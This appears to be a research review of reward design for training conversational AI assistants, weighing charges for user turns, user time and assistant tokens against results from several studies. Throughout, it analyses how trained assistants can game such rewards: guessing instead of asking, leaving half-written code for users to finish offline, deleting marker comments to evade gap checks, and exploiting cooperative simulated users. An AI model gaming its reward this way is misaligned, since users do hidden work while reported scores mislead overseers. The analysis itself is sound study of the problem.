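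Training can make an agent act hastily even without a charge for user turns. The shop reward depended only on whether the final database was correct, so the agent got no credit for obtaining confirmation. Before training, when the user's "yes" to a proposed change was inaudible, the 4-billion-parameter agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with a clearly audible user, it went ahead 78% of the time. Charging for user replies would add to the pressure to act without confirmation, but removing the charge would not eliminate it.

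### Bundled questions

An assistant can also reduce the number of replies without losing information by putting several questions in one message. If it asks all four open questions about the script together, the user replies once. At 0.2 per reply, the reward is 0.75, the same as for the single question about the date format. The user still has to make the same design decisions, which takes most of nine minutes instead of two.

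Zhang and colleagues limited the number of messages, so their agents could still put several questions in each one. The share of messages with more than one question rose from 52.5% without a limit to 64.1% with a limit of one message. But the average number of questions per message rose only from about 1.9 to 2.1, and the limit still reduced the total number of questions by 68%. These agents had not been trained under the limit, though. An assistant trained with a charge for each user turn would have many chances to learn that a long list of questions adds no more to the charge than a short one.

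Bundling is often convenient for the user. A shopper can give a size, a colour and a maximum price in one message, which helps explain why a single message preserved nearly all the gain in the shopping tasks. It works less well when one answer determines the next question. Someone whose records contain no times, for example, should not have to think about time zones. Bao and colleagues note that people sometimes answer only half of a two-part question. Following up would take a second reply from the user, so a high charge per user turn encourages the assistant to guess the other half.

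### Answers that cover every possibility

The assistant can avoid needing a reply from the user by answering every version of the question. For the date-cleaning script, it could write one program for day-first dates and another for month-first dates, then tell the user to pick. This takes about 1,700 tokens and no replies. If the user picks correctly, the reward is 0.95, which is higher than the reward for asking once at any positive charge per user turn.

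With only two versions, the user loses little time, because skimming both programs takes about two minutes, roughly as long as answering the question and reading one. But the number of versions doubles with each uncertain detail, so three details with two possibilities each require eight programs, or about 6,800 tokens. Giving three short replies would be much quicker than reading all eight, which takes eight minutes even at the skimming speed assumed in the table and about 21 minutes at the average speed for prose.

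For code, a better way to avoid asking is to write one program with a clearly marked setting for each uncertain detail, like the placeholders that Zhu and colleagues trained models to leave. Three details then need three settings instead of eight programs. A turn price would favour this over asking, and many users would prefer it too, if they notice the settings and know what to enter. Letters and advice are harder to write this way because changing one assumption may affect the whole text.

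The evidence on long answers is indirect, because it comes from replies that weren't written to cover every possibility. Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which models could later confuse with what the user had asked for. The two reasoning models in their test wrote replies 33% longer than the other models did and lost about as much performance. A list that clearly labels each version might cause less confusion, but if the labels are poor, a real user may pick the wrong version or give up. A simulated user can read eight programs as easily as one, so training could reward long lists without the task score reflecting the time a person needs to read them.

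## Charging for both sides: designs and results

One-sided penalties go wrong because part of the effort in a conversation is free. A joint cost term charges for both the assistant's output and the user's effort. In its ideal form, it trains the assistant on

**R = S − k·a − m·u**

where, as before, *S* is the task score, *a* the number of assistant tokens, *u* the user's effort in minutes, and *k* and *m* the real costs of a token and a minute. The right-hand side is V, the value of the conversation to everyone involved, so the assistant can raise its reward only by making the conversation more worthwhile.

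### When a joint charge works

If the assistant switches from one behaviour to another, its reward changes by

**ΔR = ΔS − k·Δa − m·Δu**

Any wasteful shift lowers the reward (ΔR < 0), whether it adds to the user's effort or to the assistant's tokens, so training discourages it. Useful shifts still raise the reward, so the assistant would keep asking for details that the user can easily supply.

The argument holds only if the reward includes every real cost at its real rate and the task score measures what the user wants. Then a behaviour that raises the total cost can increase the reward only if it improves the result by more than the extra cost. If the designer charged half the real rate for everything, the assistant would still look for the lowest-cost way to reach a given task score, but it would take up too much of the user's time for small improvements.

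Here is the date-cleaning script again, at 0.02 points per user minute and 0.02 points per 1,000 assistant tokens:

| Behaviour | Task score | Token charge | Charge for user time | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ask once, then write the full script | 0.95 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.892 |
| Ask four open questions | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.760 |
| Write half and leave the rest | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.704 |
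| Guess the format | 0.60 | 0.017 | 0.14 | 0.443 |

The three behaviours that usually produce a working script now rank in the user's order of preference, the reverse of their order under the token penalty. Each minute of the user's time counts as 1,000 tokens, well below the earlier estimate of 8,300, but asking once would still rank first at any rate above 60 tokens a minute.

The reward for the guess is too low because it counts each mistake twice. If we count only the repair time and give the repaired script the same 0.95 as the others, the guess earns 0.793, which puts it second but still well behind asking once.

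The training algorithm also matters, as it did with the charge for user turns. For the 60% of users whose format the assistant guesses correctly, guessing earns 0.963 and asking earns 0.942, because guessing saves a minute. Dividing this small difference by the group's standard deviation inflates it, so the assistant can learn to guess even when the charges are right, unless training compares the average rewards for guessing and asking across everyone who might have sent the request.

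### What three designs charge for

A simulated user doesn't spend any minutes, so designers charge for text and messages instead. Wu and colleagues add a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant is to the task score, then subtract a capped token penalty:

**reward = task score + interactivity rating − min(λ × tokens, 1)**

The paper describes the penalty as covering the tokens that users read and write. For coding and mathematics, the penalty per token (λ) is 0.0005, so the total is half a point at 1,000 tokens and stops growing at 2,000. For documents, which vary more in length, λ is 0.0001.

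When the assistant is charged for both sides' tokens at one rate, it gains nothing by shifting text to the user's side of the conversation. If it leaves out 600 tokens of the script and the user types them into the chat, the total stays the same. The user is still worse off, since typing at 40 words a minute takes about six times as long as reading. If the user finishes the script in a separate editor, the total falls by 600 tokens and the assistant saves 0.3 points. However, Wu and colleagues score a solution taken from the conversation, so the assistant gets no credit for work done elsewhere.

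All of this depends on the penalty including the user's tokens. If the code counted only the assistant's tokens, the penalty would be one-sided, and only the interactivity rating would offset it. verl's *Recipe* (2025) documents a public implementation in verl, an open-source training library. Its example for mathematics gives accuracy and interactivity a weight of 1 each and the token count a weight of −0.0001, a fifth of the rate in the original paper. The documentation doesn't specify whose tokens the public code counts.

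Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put one price on each clarifying question and another on each word of the final answer:

**reward = accuracy − α × questions − β × words in the final answer**

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words of the user's final answer match the reference. When a request is ambiguous, the assistant can answer for one meaning, list answers for several meanings, or ask which one the user intends. For example, "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" could refer to the men's team or the women's. Asking is worthwhile if it adds more than α points of accuracy, and a list is worthwhile if it adds more than β points for each extra word. A list with 20 extra words must therefore add more than 2 points when β is 0.1 and more than 14 when β is 0.7.

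The prices vary between conversations, and the assistant's prompt includes them. This is useful because the right price depends on the user. A long list is awkward on a small screen or through a speaker, but some people at a desk would much rather read a list than answer a question. The design doesn't charge for the words in the assistant's questions or the user's replies, so a long question that needs a long answer costs the same as a short one.

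Zeng and colleagues charge for three things:

**cost = 0.5 × (user turns ÷ maximum) + 0.1 × (user tokens ÷ budget) + 0.4 × (visible assistant tokens ÷ budget)**

The opening request counts as a turn, but every conversation has one, so the turn charge in effect depends on the number of user replies. The maximum number of turns and the token budgets differ by task. For coding, they are 6 turns, 2,000 user tokens and 600 assistant tokens. One more user turn adds the same charge as 125 visible assistant tokens, which take about 23 seconds to read. The charge for a token the user types is about a thirteenth of the charge for one the user reads, so nearly all the charge for a reply comes from the turn itself. The reward multiplies the total charge by 0.01.

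None of the three charges for waiting, looking things up or finishing the job outside the conversation. The simulated users also do little of the assistant's work. Zeng and colleagues, for example, instruct their simulated users not to write code or draft the document. The results are therefore more informative about questions, guesses and long answers than about half-finished work.

### Whether assistants respond to the price

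Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and used another copy as the simulated user. They tested it on trivia questions, many of them ambiguous, and on questions about financial documents that only the assistant could see. During training, the assistant lost 0, 2 or 20 points for asking the user a question and 0.1, 0.7 or 5 points for each word of the answer. It could ask at most one question.

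To deal with the lucky-guess problem, their method averages each strategy's reward over all the meanings the user might have had, for each request and pair of prices. It then trains the assistant on the best conversations that followed the winning strategy. When they skipped the averaging and chose the highest-scoring conversations, the reward on ambiguous trivia questions after one round of training was −11.5 instead of 2.0. On ambiguous financial questions, the difference was only about one point. Accuracy barely changed on either set, so the averaging seems to have prevented high token and turn charges more than wrong guesses.

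After three rounds, the assistant asked less often as questions became more expensive. Larger models that only read the prices in their prompts did not respond as reliably:

| Share of trivia conversations with a question | Free | 2 points | 20 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

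Both Gemini models are old, and a current model might do better from the prompt alone, so the trained model's results matter more here. With no charge for questions, the assistant faced a one-sided charge, only for the words of its answer, and it asked questions three times as often as it did when each one was charged 20 points. Raising the charge per word from 0.1 to 5 points cut the share of conversations with a list from 28.9% to 9.5%. The assistant therefore moved towards whichever behaviour was charged less, as expected from the arguments about one-sided penalties. Its behaviour also changed smoothly with charges not used in training.

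The training improved both accuracy and reward on ambiguous requests:

| Assistant | Financial accuracy | Financial reward | Trivia accuracy | Trivia reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained, always answers directly | 52.3 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 1.3 |
| Untrained, always asks first | 62.7 | 45.5 | 16.3 | −9.6 |
| Trained | 65.7 | 54.3 | 19.9 | 6.6 |

A question from the untrained model added about 10 points of accuracy on financial documents and 2 on trivia. With a charge of 20 points per question, an average question therefore isn't worth asking on either test, so asking few is the right response to the reward. Whether that suits the user depends on whether 20 points is a fair charge. If answering a question takes the user a minute, long enough to read 238 words, the charge for a question should be about the same as for 238 words of the model's answer. Only one of the nine combinations of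 charges used in training comes close, at 20 points per question and 0.1 per word, which makes a question equivalent to 200 words. Berant and colleagues leave inferring the right charges for a given user to future work.

The trained assistant still asked a question in 20.6% of conversations about unambiguous financial requests. Questions carried no penalty in a third of the training conditions, so some unnecessary ones are expected.

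The assistant's individual decisions followed the prices less closely than its averages did. When raising the price of asking a question from 0 to 20 changed the best strategy, the assistant made the right change 62% of the time on financial questions and 45% on trivia. For the price of words, the figures were only 14% and 9%. Berant and colleagues think the untrained model wrote better questions than lists, so the training examples of asking were better.

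### What happened to the user's effort

In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the assistant wrote less and its results improved. Compared with the untrained model, their most interactive version wrote 20% fewer tokens per conversation when editing documents, 18% fewer in coding and 30% fewer in mathematics. Its code passed the tests 13.0% of the time, up from 9.3%, and its accuracy in mathematics rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. But the evaluation counted only the assistant's tokens, which would also have fallen if the assistant had left more of the typing to the user. The simulated results therefore can't show whether the user and assistant together wrote less.

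Their study with people is more useful because it measured time. Each of 201 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three anonymized assistants. Those who worked with the trained assistant spent 10.4% less time than those with the untrained one, and 15.6% less than those with an untrained model prompted to ask questions. They also rated their documents higher. The average conversation took 28.4 minutes, including breaks, so the 10.4% saving is roughly three minutes. Everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so most of the saving must have come from quicker turns.

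This is good evidence that training on whole conversations can save users time without making the result worse, but it doesn't show that the token charge was responsible. The reward also included the interactivity rating, and no experiment removed the token charge alone. The ablation experiments mostly varied how many future turns the reward covered. Some participants praised the assistant's questions for making them think of things they had missed, so better questions may explain the saved time. Others complained that it asked for information they had already given.

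Another test suggests that the charge did little to prevent unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues tested the assistant they had trained on coding with both clear and ambiguous questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, and on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. At the coding rate, the charge for a 40-token exchange is only 0.02 points, while the interactivity rating can add as much as a full point.

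Zeng and colleagues report the user's replies separately, which makes their experiment the better test of a joint charge. Their assistant drafts an answer privately, predicts how the user will reply, and revises the draft up to three times before showing it. They train the predictions on the simulated user's actual replies. They also trained versions without the charge, without the prediction training, and without either:

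| Version | Math score | Coding score | Writing score | Math replies | Coding replies | Writing replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Charge and prediction | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 | 2.24 | 2.57 | 3.89 |
| Prediction only | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 | 2.23 | 2.98 | 5.00 |
| Charge only | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 4.69 |
| Neither | 77.2 | 48.1 | 18.1 | 2.42 | 3.29 | 4.79 |

The scores, out of 100, measure the share of problems solved in the mathematics task, tests passed in the coding task, and overlap with a reference article in the writing task. The reply counts exclude conversations that ended at the first turn.

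With prediction training, the charge reduced replies by 14% in coding and 22% in writing but did not change them in mathematics. Visible assistant text fell in all three, by 38% in mathematics, 13% in coding and 31% in writing. Because the reward included a charge for both replies and visible text, the assistant could not increase its reward just by trading one for the other, and neither rose noticeably. Without prediction training, the charge reduced replies by 16% in coding but only 2% in writing.

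### Why removing the charge raised scores

The version with prediction training but no charge had the highest task score in every domain. Adding the charge lowered the score by 2.5 points in mathematics, 3.4 in coding and 0.1 in writing.

The charge is too small to justify the losses in mathematics and coding. A charge for effort might be expected to make results slightly worse in return for shorter conversations, but this one can lower a conversation's reward by at most 0.01, which equals one point on this scale. Even if we apply the charge to both versions, the one trained without it earns a higher average reward, so if the drops are real, training with the charge produced a worse policy by that measure too.

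The drops may be due to chance, since each score comes from a single training run and the standard errors are about 1.6 points in mathematics and 3.1 in coding. Without prediction training, the charge did not clearly change the score in any domain.

The training algorithm is another possible explanation, because even a small charge has its full effect when the conversations in a group tie on the task score. Ties are common in mathematics, where each conversation scores either 0 or 1. If each of the four conversations in a group had an independent 80% chance of success, all four would succeed in 41% of groups, and the real share is probably higher because some problems are much easier than others. From these groups, the assistant learns only to reduce the charge. It does much of its mathematical reasoning in the visible draft, so a charge for visible text discourages reasoning as well as padding.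 Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the large fall in visible text.

Whether the user benefits depends on the task. In writing, the charge saved about 1.1 replies and 436 visible tokens per conversation, or roughly two and a half minutes if a reply takes one minute, and the score hardly changed. In coding, it saved about 0.6 minutes but lowered the score by 3.4 points, so it is worthwhile only if a minute of the user's time is worth more than 5 points. In mathematics, the threshold is about 2.5 points. The script example valued a minute at 2 points. At that rate, the charge helps users in writing, slightly harms them in mathematics, and harms them more in coding.

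### Price and skill

Zeng and colleagues also applied the same charge to plain training, which used a simpler prompt and no predictions or private revisions. This raised the untrained model's score from 34.0 to 48.9 in coding and from 13.7 to 17.9 in writing. But the conversations ended as soon as the assistant produced its first program or draft, so it never used the user's feedback. In writing, it sent only one message, even though its prompt told it to ask questions first. In coding, the average score for programs that failed at least one test stayed at 30.0. When the version trained with both the charge and predictions produced a failed first program, its score reached 38.4 one turn later and 46.2 by the end.

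The charge for user turns did not create the apparent habit of guessing too early in these conversations, though such a charge would be expected to encourage it. The untrained model also ended every writing conversation at the first draft, and plain training slightly lengthened the coding conversations, from 1.65 assistant turns to 2.01. The charge-only version in the table used the same reward as plain training but averaged 3.8 turns in coding and 5.7 in writing. It differed from plain training in its private revisions and in its prompt, which specified when to ask, draft or submit.

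The charge did not correct the model's existing habit of drafting without asking questions first. If all four conversations about a writing request end after one message, they differ only in the quality and length of the draft, so training provides no evidence of how much reward a question would have earned. A joint charge can make asking the most rewarding choice, but training can reinforce asking only if the assistant sometimes does it.

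Longer conversations did not by themselves improve scores. The charge-only version scored 47.0 in coding and 18.0 in writing, about the same as plain training, while its users wrote roughly three replies in coding and five in writing. Plain training ended conversations earlier, so it was the better choice if the user's time counts. Adding prediction training under the same reward raised the scores to 51.1 and 19.1 and reduced replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

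The reward alone did not teach the assistant to predict users' replies. In coding, its score for word overlap between predicted and actual replies rose from 14.0 to 43.8 when it was trained directly on prediction. When it was trained with only the charge and task score, it ended at 12.8.

In writing, even the best version scored only 1.2 points higher than plain training on overlap with the reference article, and it needed almost four replies from the user. Word overlap is a poor measure of how useful a document is, so it's hard to say whether a real person would find the gain worth those replies. In coding, the 2.1-point advantage is smaller than the standard error.

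Encouraging questions directly did not help either. Zeng and colleagues added a bonus that kept the assistant's choice of action varied, which raised questions from 0% to 22% of its actions in mathematics, from 3% to 21% in coding and from 33% to 46% in writing. Scores fell by 7.1, 2.1 and 0.3 points respectively. They argue that the original mix already suited the tasks, since a mathematics problem is complete as stated and a writing request leaves most of the document open.

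In coding, the best version of the assistant rarely asked questions and instead showed the user a program to correct. This works well with a simulated user that compares each program with a full specification and names the most important mismatch. A real user might not notice a wrong date format until after running the script, in which case a question about the format would have been worth asking. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested their assistant with people.

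The experiments by Berant and colleagues also separate the decision to ask from the ability to ask well. One financial table listed "transition costs and project assets" twice, under different categories, and a user wanted to know in which year the figure was below 100 million. The untrained and trained models each asked one question and were charged for it. The untrained model asked what the user meant by "less than 100 million" and then gave the wrong year. The trained model asked which category the user meant and got the year right.

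Berant and colleagues trained the assistant only on which action to take, not on the wording of its questions and answers. After one round, its accuracy on ambiguous financial questions was 50.8, below both the untrained model's 55.3 and the full method's 62.4. Some of the benefit of training on wording comes from learning the expected answer format, because training on direct answers alone raised accuracy by about 5 points.

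Deciding when to ask remains difficult even with explicit prices. Berant and colleagues worked out, for each request and pair of prices, which strategy would have earned the trained assistant the highest average reward. On ambiguous financial questions, always choosing that strategy would have raised the reward from 54.3 to 65.2. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the strategy that looks best in hindsight is sometimes just lucky. Always choosing the best strategy would have meant asking in 43.5% of conversations, and the trained assistant asked in 42.9%. It had learned how often to ask at those prices but still often asked about the wrong requests.

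## Where a joint account can still fail

A joint cost term removes the incentive to shift costs only if it includes every cost, weights each one correctly, and is used with a simulated user that behaves like a real one. Existing designs fall short on all three. Researchers have measured some of the resulting problems, particularly the differences between simulated and real users. Other problems, such as uncounted work that the user finishes offline, follow from the reward formula, but nobody seems to have observed a trained assistant exploiting them.

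### Work the user finishes elsewhere

Suppose a designer charges 0.1 points per user reply and 0.02 points per 1,000 assistant tokens. The assistant writes half of the date-cleaning script, and the user finishes it in a separate editor without replying.

| Behaviour | Task score | Token charge | Reply charge | Reward | User minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Write half, and the user finishes it offline | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.944 | about 12 |
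| Ask once, then write the full script | 0.95 | 0.018 | 0.1 | 0.832 | 2 |

Writing half the script scores 0.112 points higher than asking once, although the user spends about ten more minutes on the task. Only 0.012 points of that lead come from the saved tokens. The other 0.1 comes from the charge for a user reply, which the designer added to protect the user. When the charge is for the user's minutes instead of replies, asking once scores 0.188 points higher.

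This can happen only if the task score is based on the finished script. A simulation that tests the code in the conversation would give the half-written version a low score. But if the user and the assistant work on a shared file, the tests run on that file no matter who wrote it. In three of the four tasks that Imai and colleagues studied, the user and the agent share a workspace, and a language model grades the finished plan or report. Their study was an evaluation, so it did not train an assistant to exploit this kind of scoring.

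Scoring only the assistant's own work, the remedy considered earlier, would fix the problem in the example. The lower token penalty used here would also mean that small omissions raise the reward less often. Leaving out a function that 2% of the tests cover would raise it only if the function were longer than 1,000 tokens.

Another remedy is to charge for the unfinished parts. After the conversation, a separate model could complete whatever is missing, and the designer could convert the added text into human time. The missing 600 tokens are about 450 words, which take 11 minutes to type at 40 words a minute. At 0.02 points a minute, that lowers the half-written script's reward to about 0.72. The time estimate can be rough, because asking once ranks first with any estimate above 5.6 minutes.

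The model that looks for gaps should compare the program with the request and run it. If it only searched for comments such as "add the rest here", training would teach the assistant to delete the comments. The designer should also charge the assistant very little for leaving a marked setting that only the user can fill in, since filling it in takes seconds.

A third possibility is to estimate what users think but don't write. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, note that someone may notice that an answer is incomplete and just rephrase the request. They trained simulated users on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Before each message, the simulated user privately rates the last answer from 1 to 5 and records whether it followed the instructions fully, partly or not at all. A designer could use a low private rating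 to reduce the reward for an unfinished answer, even if the user doesn't complain.

The ratings are still fairly weak evidence. In held-out conversations, ratings from the largest trained model had a correlation of 0.45 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.42 for a model of the same size that was only prompted to act as a user. The reference ratings came from another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rated only answers that the user replied to. The training data therefore have no rating for the last answer in a conversation, which is the one that matters when a user takes half a script and leaves.

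### What a minute is worth

Even a complete list of costs needs a relative price, meaning the number of assistant tokens that count as much as one unit of user effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, show how much can depend on it. They ran eight models at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons and how many steps it takes, and added the value of the user's waiting time to the computing bill:

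**full cost = computing bill + hourly wage × (tokens generated ÷ tokens per second) ÷ 3,600**

Waiting time was valued at the average US wage, $33.54 an hour. On software repairs that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, its average bill at the highest setting tested was $1.24. About six minutes of waiting per task raised the cost to $4.62, so user time made up 73% of the total. Across the models and settings compared on agent tasks, waiting accounted for 58% to 98% of the full cost.

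The calculation assumes that the user sits idle while the model generates text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people may do something else in the meantime. If the user is idle for only a tenth of the wait, the full cost falls from $4.62 to $1.58, and user time makes up 21% of it. The formula also leaves out queues and the time that tools take to run, which would raise the cost for an idle user. The $4.62 is an estimate under stated assumptions, and the study did not time any users.

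The value placed on a user's waiting time can change which policy is best. Sun and colleagues tested two policies on a set of command-line tasks. The first always used the highest setting, and the second started at the lowest and retried at the highest after a failed check. For GPT-5.6-luna, the second policy raised the computing bill by 8.2% but lowered the full cost by 5.1%. A designer who counted only computation would therefore choose the first policy, while one who assumed that users can't do other work while they wait would choose the second.

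No single price can suit every user, because people's time differs in value and they spend the wait differently. Take the earlier example of an agent that spends 50,000 tokens ($2) finding a fact the user could supply in a minute. At 100 tokens a second, the search takes a little over eight minutes. The total cost is then:

| User | Agent asks | Agent searches while the user works on something else | Agent searches while the user waits |
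|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time worth $20 an hour | $0.33 | $2.00 | $4.78 |
| Time worth $300 an hour | $5.00 | $2.00 | $43.67 |

The agent should always ask the first user, but it should ask the second only if that user is waiting. The account therefore needs different weights at different times of day, even for one person. The table also leaves out how much a question disrupts someone who has moved on to other work, which would make asking less worthwhile in that case.

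Berant and colleagues put the prices in the assistant's prompt, which would let one assistant serve both users. But someone would still have to supply the right prices, and most people have never thought about how many tokens a minute of their time is worth.

### Judging conversations by quality and cost

One way to look for a price is to study how quality and effort combine in real conversations. Imai and colleagues built a joint account for this purpose, to judge sessions instead of training an assistant. Their productivity index is

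**productivity = z(quality) − z(cost)**

where cost is user tokens plus half of agent tokens, and *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the same task. The data cover travel planning, data analysis and literature reviews with AI agents, and 42 sessions in which university students made charts with GPT-5.1. A language model graded the finished work from 1 to 5. Its grades had a correlation of about 0.7 with those of human graders.

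In the index, one standard deviation of cost cancels one standard deviation of quality, so their relative weight depends on how much each varies in the sample. Adding a few very large sessions would increase the spread in cost and make each token count for less. This is reasonable for comparing sessions within a study, but it gives a designer no reason to use the same weighting in training.

When Imai and colleagues varied the weight on agent tokens from 0.5 to 2, the rankings changed fairly little, with a correlation of at least 0.77 between the rankings under any two weights. This is reassuring for evaluation, but less so for training. In ordinary sessions, the user and the agent probably both write more when the work takes longer, so changing the weight has little effect on the order. But training can lead an agent to the exceptions, such as a short answer that leaves the user with an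 hour of work.

Imai and colleagues acknowledge that tokens don't measure attention, mental load or the effort of checking an answer. Two 300-token travel plans count equally in their index, even if one includes booking links and the other leaves the user to look up every flight.

User ratings don't reliably fill this gap. If ratings reflected effort, people would give lower ratings to sessions that took more effort than others of similar quality. Of six ratings the study examined, only overall satisfaction clearly showed this pattern, with a correlation of −0.24. The students' confidence in their charts was instead higher in sessions that took more effort, with a correlation of +0.41. Imai and colleagues suggest that people may treat effort as an investment. If so, a designer who trained an assistant on users' confidence could end up rewarding it for taking up their time.

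The results also suggest that the right penalty for requiring a user's reply depends on the task. Sessions in which the agent asked more often tended to be more productive in literature reviews (correlation +0.35) and travel planning (+0.24), but not in data analysis or chart-making. The first two tasks depend more on preferences that the user hasn't stated. Imai and colleagues call for experiments that train or prompt agents to ask earlier, which could test whether the questions cause the difference.

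### Charges that stop growing

A cap limits how many points a long conversation can lose, but tokens beyond the cap add no further charge. At 0.0001 points per token and a cap of 1 point, the charge stops growing at 1 ÷ 0.0001 = 10,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues used these values for documents, while their higher charge per token for mathematics reaches the cap at 2,000 tokens.

Most document conversations were well below the limit, because the assistants averaged 2,000 to 2,490 tokens per conversation. In mathematics, the average ranged from 2,370 tokens for the best trained version to 3,400 for the untrained model, so the average conversation passed the limit even before counting the user's tokens.

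Beyond the limit, a conversation of 2,500 tokens and one of 5,000 both lose 1 point. If both reach the right answer, their rewards can differ only in the interactivity rating, which can add as much as 1 point for engaging the user. The reward may therefore encourage the assistant to prolong the conversation without penalizing it for the user's extra reading and typing.

The results don't show this happening. Mathematics conversations became 30% shorter with training, possibly because the charge still applied during much of it. To score a response, Wu and colleagues simulated at most two further turns, so many of the scored conversations would have been shorter than the complete ones. They also chose the lower rate for documents partly because a long document could otherwise easily reach the limit on the charge.

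There is a good reason to limit the charge. Without a cap, a 10,000-token mathematics conversation would lose 5 points, while the task score and the interactivity rating can add only 2 between them. The assistant might learn to abandon hard problems early. A charge that flattens gradually would avoid both problems:

**charge = λ·n ÷ (1 + λ·n)**

Here *n* is the number of tokens and λ is the initial charge per token. At λ = 0.0005, the total charge is 0.5 points at 2,000 tokens, 0.67 at 4,000 and 0.8 at 8,000. It rises with every added token but never reaches 1.

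### Hidden work that nobody charges for

Zeng and colleagues charge the assistant only for visible text, not for the drafts it writes and revises in private. The assistant can therefore save the user effort by using more of the provider's computation. This also shifts work, from the user to the provider, though it often benefits everyone overall.

Three hidden drafts of 600 tokens each cost 7.2 cents at the earlier price of $40 per million tokens. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the drafts must save 13 seconds to cover their cost. If the user also waits 18 seconds for them to be generated at 100 tokens a second, they must save 31 seconds. Avoiding a single one-minute reply would still justify the drafts.

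More hidden work isn't always worth its cost. In the effort-setting experiments by Sun and colleagues, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest on tasks that a model solved at every setting. On the software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average bill rose from $0.27 at low effort to the $1.24 already mentioned, even though the model had solved all of those tasks at low effort.

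On harder tasks, the extra work often helped. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76.4% of the command-line tasks at low effort and 85.4% at high effort. It solved 82.0% at the next setting above high, but each task ran only once, so that drop may be chance. If training doesn't charge the assistant for hidden tokens, it gives the assistant no incentive to use fewer of them on the easy tasks.

Charging for every token the assistant generates would still miss much of the computing bill, because an agent's model processes the whole conversation so far at each step. Providers bill for that input, which accounted for $0.60 of the $1.24. When Sun and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6-luna, the agent averaged 21.5 model calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and the total cost was 4.58 times as high. They changed a setting instead of training the model under a new charge, but the result shows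 that cutting one kind of token can increase another.

Some developers already penalize hidden tokens. According to Sun and colleagues' summary of published training methods, Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget that includes its reasoning, and Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a penalty per token. The summary doesn't mention either developer penalizing its model for the effort it required of users. If neither did, these penalties were one-sided, and correcting them would require a penalty for user effort rather than another for tokens.

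### Simulated users who stay and cooperate

Every design so far relies on simulated users. If those users don't act like people, even correct charges apply to the wrong behaviour. This is the best-documented problem in this section.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated users tended to provide all their information early and showed little uncertainty. When an agent made a mistake, they quietly adjusted, whereas people were more likely to object. They also gave higher ratings than people did, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high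 by 18% of the scale.

These differences can distort training in opposite directions. If the simulated user volunteers everything at the start, the assistant has little to gain from asking a question and learns to answer at once. If the simulated user answers every question helpfully, even a vague question can be worth the charge for asking it, as Deng and colleagues found. A joint charge corrects neither problem, because it applies to the replies that the simulated user writes, not the ones a person would have to write.

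The participants in that comparison were acting out assigned tasks, so they had little reason of their own to give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulated customer the beginning of each conversation, asked for the next message, and had a language model classify both that message and the one the real customer sent.

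The simulated customers closely resembled people who eventually bought. They were much less like the people who did not:

| Messages from eventual non-buyers | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Resisting the sale | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering the purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% |

Telling the simulated customers they could be impatient or uninterested reduced their average excess interest to about a fifth. But it mostly made the simulated buyers less keen, so the difference in accuracy between buyers and non-buyers barely changed. The study probably understates the problem, because it compares only messages and a customer who leaves sends none. Walking away from a sales pitch also differs from giving up on a program, so these percentages can't be used as abandonment rates for an assistant.

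In the offline example, asking once would earn the higher reward if users abandoned the half-written script more than about 12% of the time. The assistant would learn this only if it trained with simulated users who sometimes give up.

The choice of simulated user can also change the result by more than the charge does. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model playing the customer, which moved the success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. It also compared simulated users with real participants in the United States and found an average gap in success of about 15 points across tasks of different difficulty. Zeng and colleagues' joint charge lowered their coding score by 3.4 points. The tasks differ, but an effect of that size, measured with a single simulated user, might not hold with another.

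Suh and colleagues found in their test with people that training simulated users on human messages helps. They also tested the trained assistants with different simulated users. When a role-playing model acted as the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100, and the assistant trained with a model fine-tuned on human messages scored 88.7. When the fine-tuned model acted as the user, the same assistants scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively. The fine-tuned user also became harder to satisfy as conversations went on, while a role-playing user stayed about equally difficult throughout. A designer who used only the role-playing user could therefore underestimate the harm of a long conversation.

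Phan and colleagues trained their own simulated users to show 13 difficult habits, including changing requirements and refusing to clarify. On the benchmark where commercial models had overstated the agent's success rate, every purpose-built simulated user brought that rate within 10.3 points of the rate with real people, while every off-the-shelf model left it at least 14.9 points away. Agents trained with the new simulated user also did better with nine unfamiliar ones than agents trained with GPT-5.5. However, those nine were also simulated, and a simulation can match the real success rate without matching how much effort real users spend.

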